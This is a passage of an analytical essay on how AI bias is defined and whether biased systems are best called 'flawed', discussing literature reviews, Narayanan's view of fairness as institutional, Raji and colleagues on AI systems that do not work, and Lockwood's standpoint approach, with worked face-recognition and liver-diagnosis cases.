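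The review also found that 155 of the papers, or 82%, did not define bias in words. In 61 of these, the researchers gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. The rest relied on a mathematical measure. One team scored models from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning unbiased. Under that measure, only something that lowers the score counts as a flaw, so any harm the score does not capture is left out.

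Ghosh and Wilson add that 163 of the papers presented a new benchmark or a new method for reducing bias, but only 20 explained how to apply their findings in real systems. They also object to equating bias with harm. For example, a program that gives old people priority for flu vaccinations favours one age group, but with good reason, because flu is more dangerous to them.

These percentages are good evidence of a narrow focus, though they may exaggerate it. For two of the venues, Ghosh and Wilson looked only at the first 250 search results. They also screened papers for whether they produced a new system or improved an existing one, which probably favoured technical work, and left out papers that studied why biases arise.

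The broader review by Jarrahi and colleagues shows that the word has many meanings. Only three of its 18 topics were mainly about social and ethical problems. In one of the others, researchers deliberately bias a search procedure towards promising solutions so that it finishes sooner. In another, they give image software the human tendency to look at the centre of a picture, which helps it predict what people will notice.

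Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the field needs a more cohesive understanding of bias. However, some of the variety they found comes from unrelated uses of the word rather than from disagreement between researchers. They searched for the word itself, so they also found work on the adjustable constants in neural networks, which engineers call biases, and on uneven brightness in brain scans, which radiologists call a bias field.

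Confusion over "bias" leads to errors when one argument uses the word in two senses. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) examines the slogans that algorithms can replace people and that algorithms cannot be biased. Together, these slogans quickly lead to absurd conclusions, which the paper attributes partly to equivocation over "bias".

### Fairness as a property of institutions

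The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan spent years in the movement for algorithmic fairness and co-wrote a textbook on it before moving on to other work. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the movement has prevented very little harm. A category error gives a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a weight to a day of the week. He thinks calling an algorithm fair is effectively this kind of mistake, because fairness is a property of the whole arrangement that reaches a decision, including the officials, the rules and the chance to appeal.

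Narayanan's main example is the COMPAS risk scores. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in their errors. Courts would still have been locking people up for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, and defendants would still have faced scores that were hard to understand or challenge. Narayanan does not insist that this kind of detention is always wrong, but he thinks the focus on unequal error rates crowded out the debate about it.

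Kentucky's use of risk scores supports his point about whole arrangements. When the state introduced the scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The research he quotes found that this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than judges. An auditor who tested only the scores would have missed this difference between judges.

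Narayanan calls fairness work on hiring software a bandage for a bandage. In his account, employers do not know how to identify good workers, automated screening hides this, and bias audits make the screening look respectable. Vendors advertise passing these audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video, one video-interview tool scored it much higher. A program that scored applicants at random would pass most bias audits. Employers use these tools mainly for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the indignity falls mostly on poorer people, and no fairness measure for a single tool can detect that.

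He found only a few cases in which people diagnosed a discriminatory algorithm and an adequate remedy followed. Facebook changed how it delivered some advertisements, a British police force altered a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, and Amazon scrapped a program that marked down women's CVs rather than fixing it. More often, he found that the real problem was a broken institution, the lack of a proper appeal, or a political disagreement. In 2016 white Americans were more than twice as likely as Black Americans to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency, so its system may have worked as intended. He argues that no definition of fairness will settle how far a shop must make up for a history of segregation, which is a question for democratic politics.

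"Category error" is too strong for some of the systems in this literature. In Kentucky a judge made the final decision, so the score's statistical properties revealed little about what happened to defendants. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by contrast, selected its highest-scoring patients automatically, so a better label could directly change whom it selected. The more automatically an institution acts on a score, the more the score's errors become errors in the institution's decisions. Narayanan allows for this, since he still accepts unequal error rates as a warning sign that a whole system may discriminate.

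It is also uncertain whether repairs hinder reform. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of technical methods, concedes that surface repairs can create an "illusion of incremental progress". Narayanan suspects that companies use audits to create this illusion, but acknowledges that the effect is hard to test.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff makes the objection in openly political terms in his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the conclusion to a 2025 book. He rejects the words "bugs", "flaws" and "glitches" because they present the technology as a given and its harms as imperfections that engineers will fix. In his view, researchers who look for biases are doing free work that the industry should do itself. He wants them to ask who gains power from a system, whom it exploits, who has a say in it and what business model funds it, and he wants the answers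 to lead to regulation.

His questions are good, but he gives too little credit to the people who measure error gaps. He observes that many harms of AI become visible only in the aggregate, because each person affected sees just one decision. Finding those harms therefore requires someone to count errors across many cases. *Gender Shades* helped the companies it criticised to improve their products, and gave Gebru and others evidence for the larger argument about who builds the technology.

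### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues defend a version of the diagnosis that is less concerned with fairness. They claim that many AI products do not do what their sellers say, and that critics often overlook this because they believe the advertising. People who worry that a product is too powerful, or who try to balance its accuracy against its fairness, have already assumed that it works. In Michigan, for example, a program falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraudulent. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

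The researchers started from a public database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No system could do the job | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, built after two-thirds of the records had proved unusable |
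| Failure after release | Real conditions or users differ from those the developers planned for | Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face searches on unsuitable pictures |
| Failure of communication | The seller misstates what the system can do | Amazon promoted face recognition at match thresholds of 80% or 85%, then told critics that police should use at least 95% |

All these cases were chosen because something had failed, so they show how varied failures are but not how common they are. Models have also become far more capable since 2021, but this does not help with the first group, because no model, however capable, can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. Greater capability also does little to stop sellers from exaggerating. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the classification for general-purpose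 models. It added that it is difficult to say definitively whether such models work, because representative tests are hard to design.

The diagnosis is also of limited use for the first group. Raji and colleagues argue that repair is not enough for a system built to do an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from faces "with no racial bias". Equal error rates would not have improved it. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in the same group, because accurate records of when and where crimes happen do not exist. Calling these products flawed invites their makers to promise an improved version, when the right response is to withdraw them.

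Where a standard does exist, victims can complain of a defect and point to what the seller promised, whereas those who complain of injustice have to win an argument about values. According to Raji and colleagues, under American law in 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers could also rely on an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, though compensation was limited to roughly the value of the sale.

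People injured by a defective product could sue even if they had not bought it. Under the malfunction doctrine, courts increasingly accepted circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product failed to do what it was obviously meant to do. This could matter a great deal for AI, because victims can rarely inspect the model, but the doctrine was largely untried there. Defective software had never led to a verdict in a product liability case, and it was unclear whether courts would treat software as a product.

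Discrimination cases become easier too. Under American law on disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, a tool has to predict what it is supposed to predict. An employer whose software is thrown off by bookshelves could lose on that ground before anyone argued about how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Narayanan's best evidence against hiring tools therefore concerns whether they work, and he cites Raji and colleagues for it. Like them, he objects to people stopping at a bias audit.

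The last argument for the diagnosis is that people need help now. If an algorithm wrongly ranks a patient as healthy this year, a better health system in twenty years will come too late. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) agrees with much of the criticism and concludes that technical methods can guarantee fairness only under unrealistic assumptions, but it still recommends them as one tool among others.

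### Two test cases

A hypothetical police force uses face recognition software that makes more mistakes for group B than for group A. Critics call the software flawed, and the developer improves its accuracy for group B until the error rates are equal. The police take this as proof that the objections have been met and connect the software to cameras in railway stations.

| | Searches per group each year | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | False matches, A | False matches, B |
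|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| After the repair | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| After the new cameras | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The repair closes the error gap and, if nothing else changed, would spare 90 people in group B a false match every year. After the expansion there is still no gap, but group B has twice as many false matches as it had at the start, and group A has twenty times as many. Even without a single false match, the police could now follow anyone who passes through a station, so for people who object to being watched, the software's accuracy is part of the harm. *“Excavating AI” Re-excavated* (2021) argues that surveillance by its nature privileges the watcher over the watched, so better categories in the training data cannot repair it.

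The diagnosis is still true of one part of this case. Robert Williams, an American whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, had every reason to call the software faulty, but it is a mistake to treat his complaint as the only one. The critics' argument also has a gap. Neither Powles and Nissenbaum nor Mühlhoff measured how often a repair leads to wider use, and a city could fix the software and still forbid the cameras.

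The second case is a program that helps doctors detect liver disease. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, cites a 2022 study by Straw and Wu in which such programs missed the disease in women at twice the rate for men, and blames training data made up mostly of male cases. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 women and 1,000 men who have the disease, and the program misses 200 of the women and 100 of the men. If a repair reduces the number of women missed to 100, another 100 women learn that they are ill.

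Here the accounts of function mostly agree. The designers meant the program to find disease, and the doctors and patients want it found so that it can be treated. Later tests can establish who was ill, so the standard does not depend on anyone's politics. The repair also gives nobody new power over the women. But just lowering the threshold for women would not be a real repair, because more healthy women would get false alarms. A tester should count those as well. And calling the AI "flawed" does not explain why the data came mostly from men, so the next program may have the same fault.

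The two cases differ in whether the people affected would still object if the system worked perfectly. The patients would have no complaint left, so "flawed" describes their problem fully and suggests the right remedy. For the travellers, who would still object, the word describes a side issue and suggests a remedy that may make things worse. A defendant with a risk score could object both to a wrong score and to being jailed because of a prediction, and repairing the software would address only the first objection.

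### Bias as a standpoint

Lockwood, an independent researcher in Britain, proposes giving up the idea that bias is an error. She argues that every AI system encodes somebody's knowledge, so none can be neutral, and a system's bias shows whose knowledge went in. She draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that all understanding starts from prejudices, by which he meant prior assumptions that may be good or bad. She therefore wants developers to add more biases, from more kinds of people, and to make them open to challenge.

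The method has three stages that repeat. Developers first examine whose assumptions shaped the system, a step Lockwood calls equity archaeology. They then work with the people the system affects to decide what problem it should solve and what would count as success. After release, they keep checking the system with those people, who may be able to demand a redesign. One of her examples is software that forecasts dengue outbreaks in Southeast Asia. It commonly relies on official figures, although social media posts often give an earlier warning.

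Her approach suits questions that have no single correct answer. A program trained on the hiring records of elite firms learns that a qualified person has a certain kind of degree and an unbroken career. Lockwood points out that such a program works as designed. Asking whose idea of "qualified" it contains would reveal the problem, which calling it defective would miss.

The objection is that the proposal makes it harder to tell a manufacturer that its product is wrong. If bias is only a standpoint, the maker of the liver program could reply that it and the female patients have different standpoints, and that both deserve a hearing. The women have a much stronger case than that, because they were ill and the program's output implied that they were not.

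Lockwood's own examples depend on errors of this kind. She writes about misdiagnoses, false negatives and skin diseases that AI fails to detect on darker skin, and she argues that wider sources of knowledge make a system more accurate. In the dengue example, she would compare the forecasts with how outbreaks unfold. Each of these requires a fact independent of anyone's standpoint.

She has part of an answer, because she denies that all knowledge is interchangeable. In her view, patients should not choose other patients' operations, and not every perspective is relevant everywhere. But she admits it is hard to decide which knowledge applies without bringing back the old grounds for excluding people, and she gives no rule for deciding. She also has not tested whether her method produces better systems than ordinary development.

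The two ideas work better together than her contrast between them suggests. An error rate can show that the liver program fails women, and an inquiry into whose cases its developers collected can explain why. Without the error rate, the developers could describe the program's standpoint in detail and still not know that it was missing one ill woman in five.
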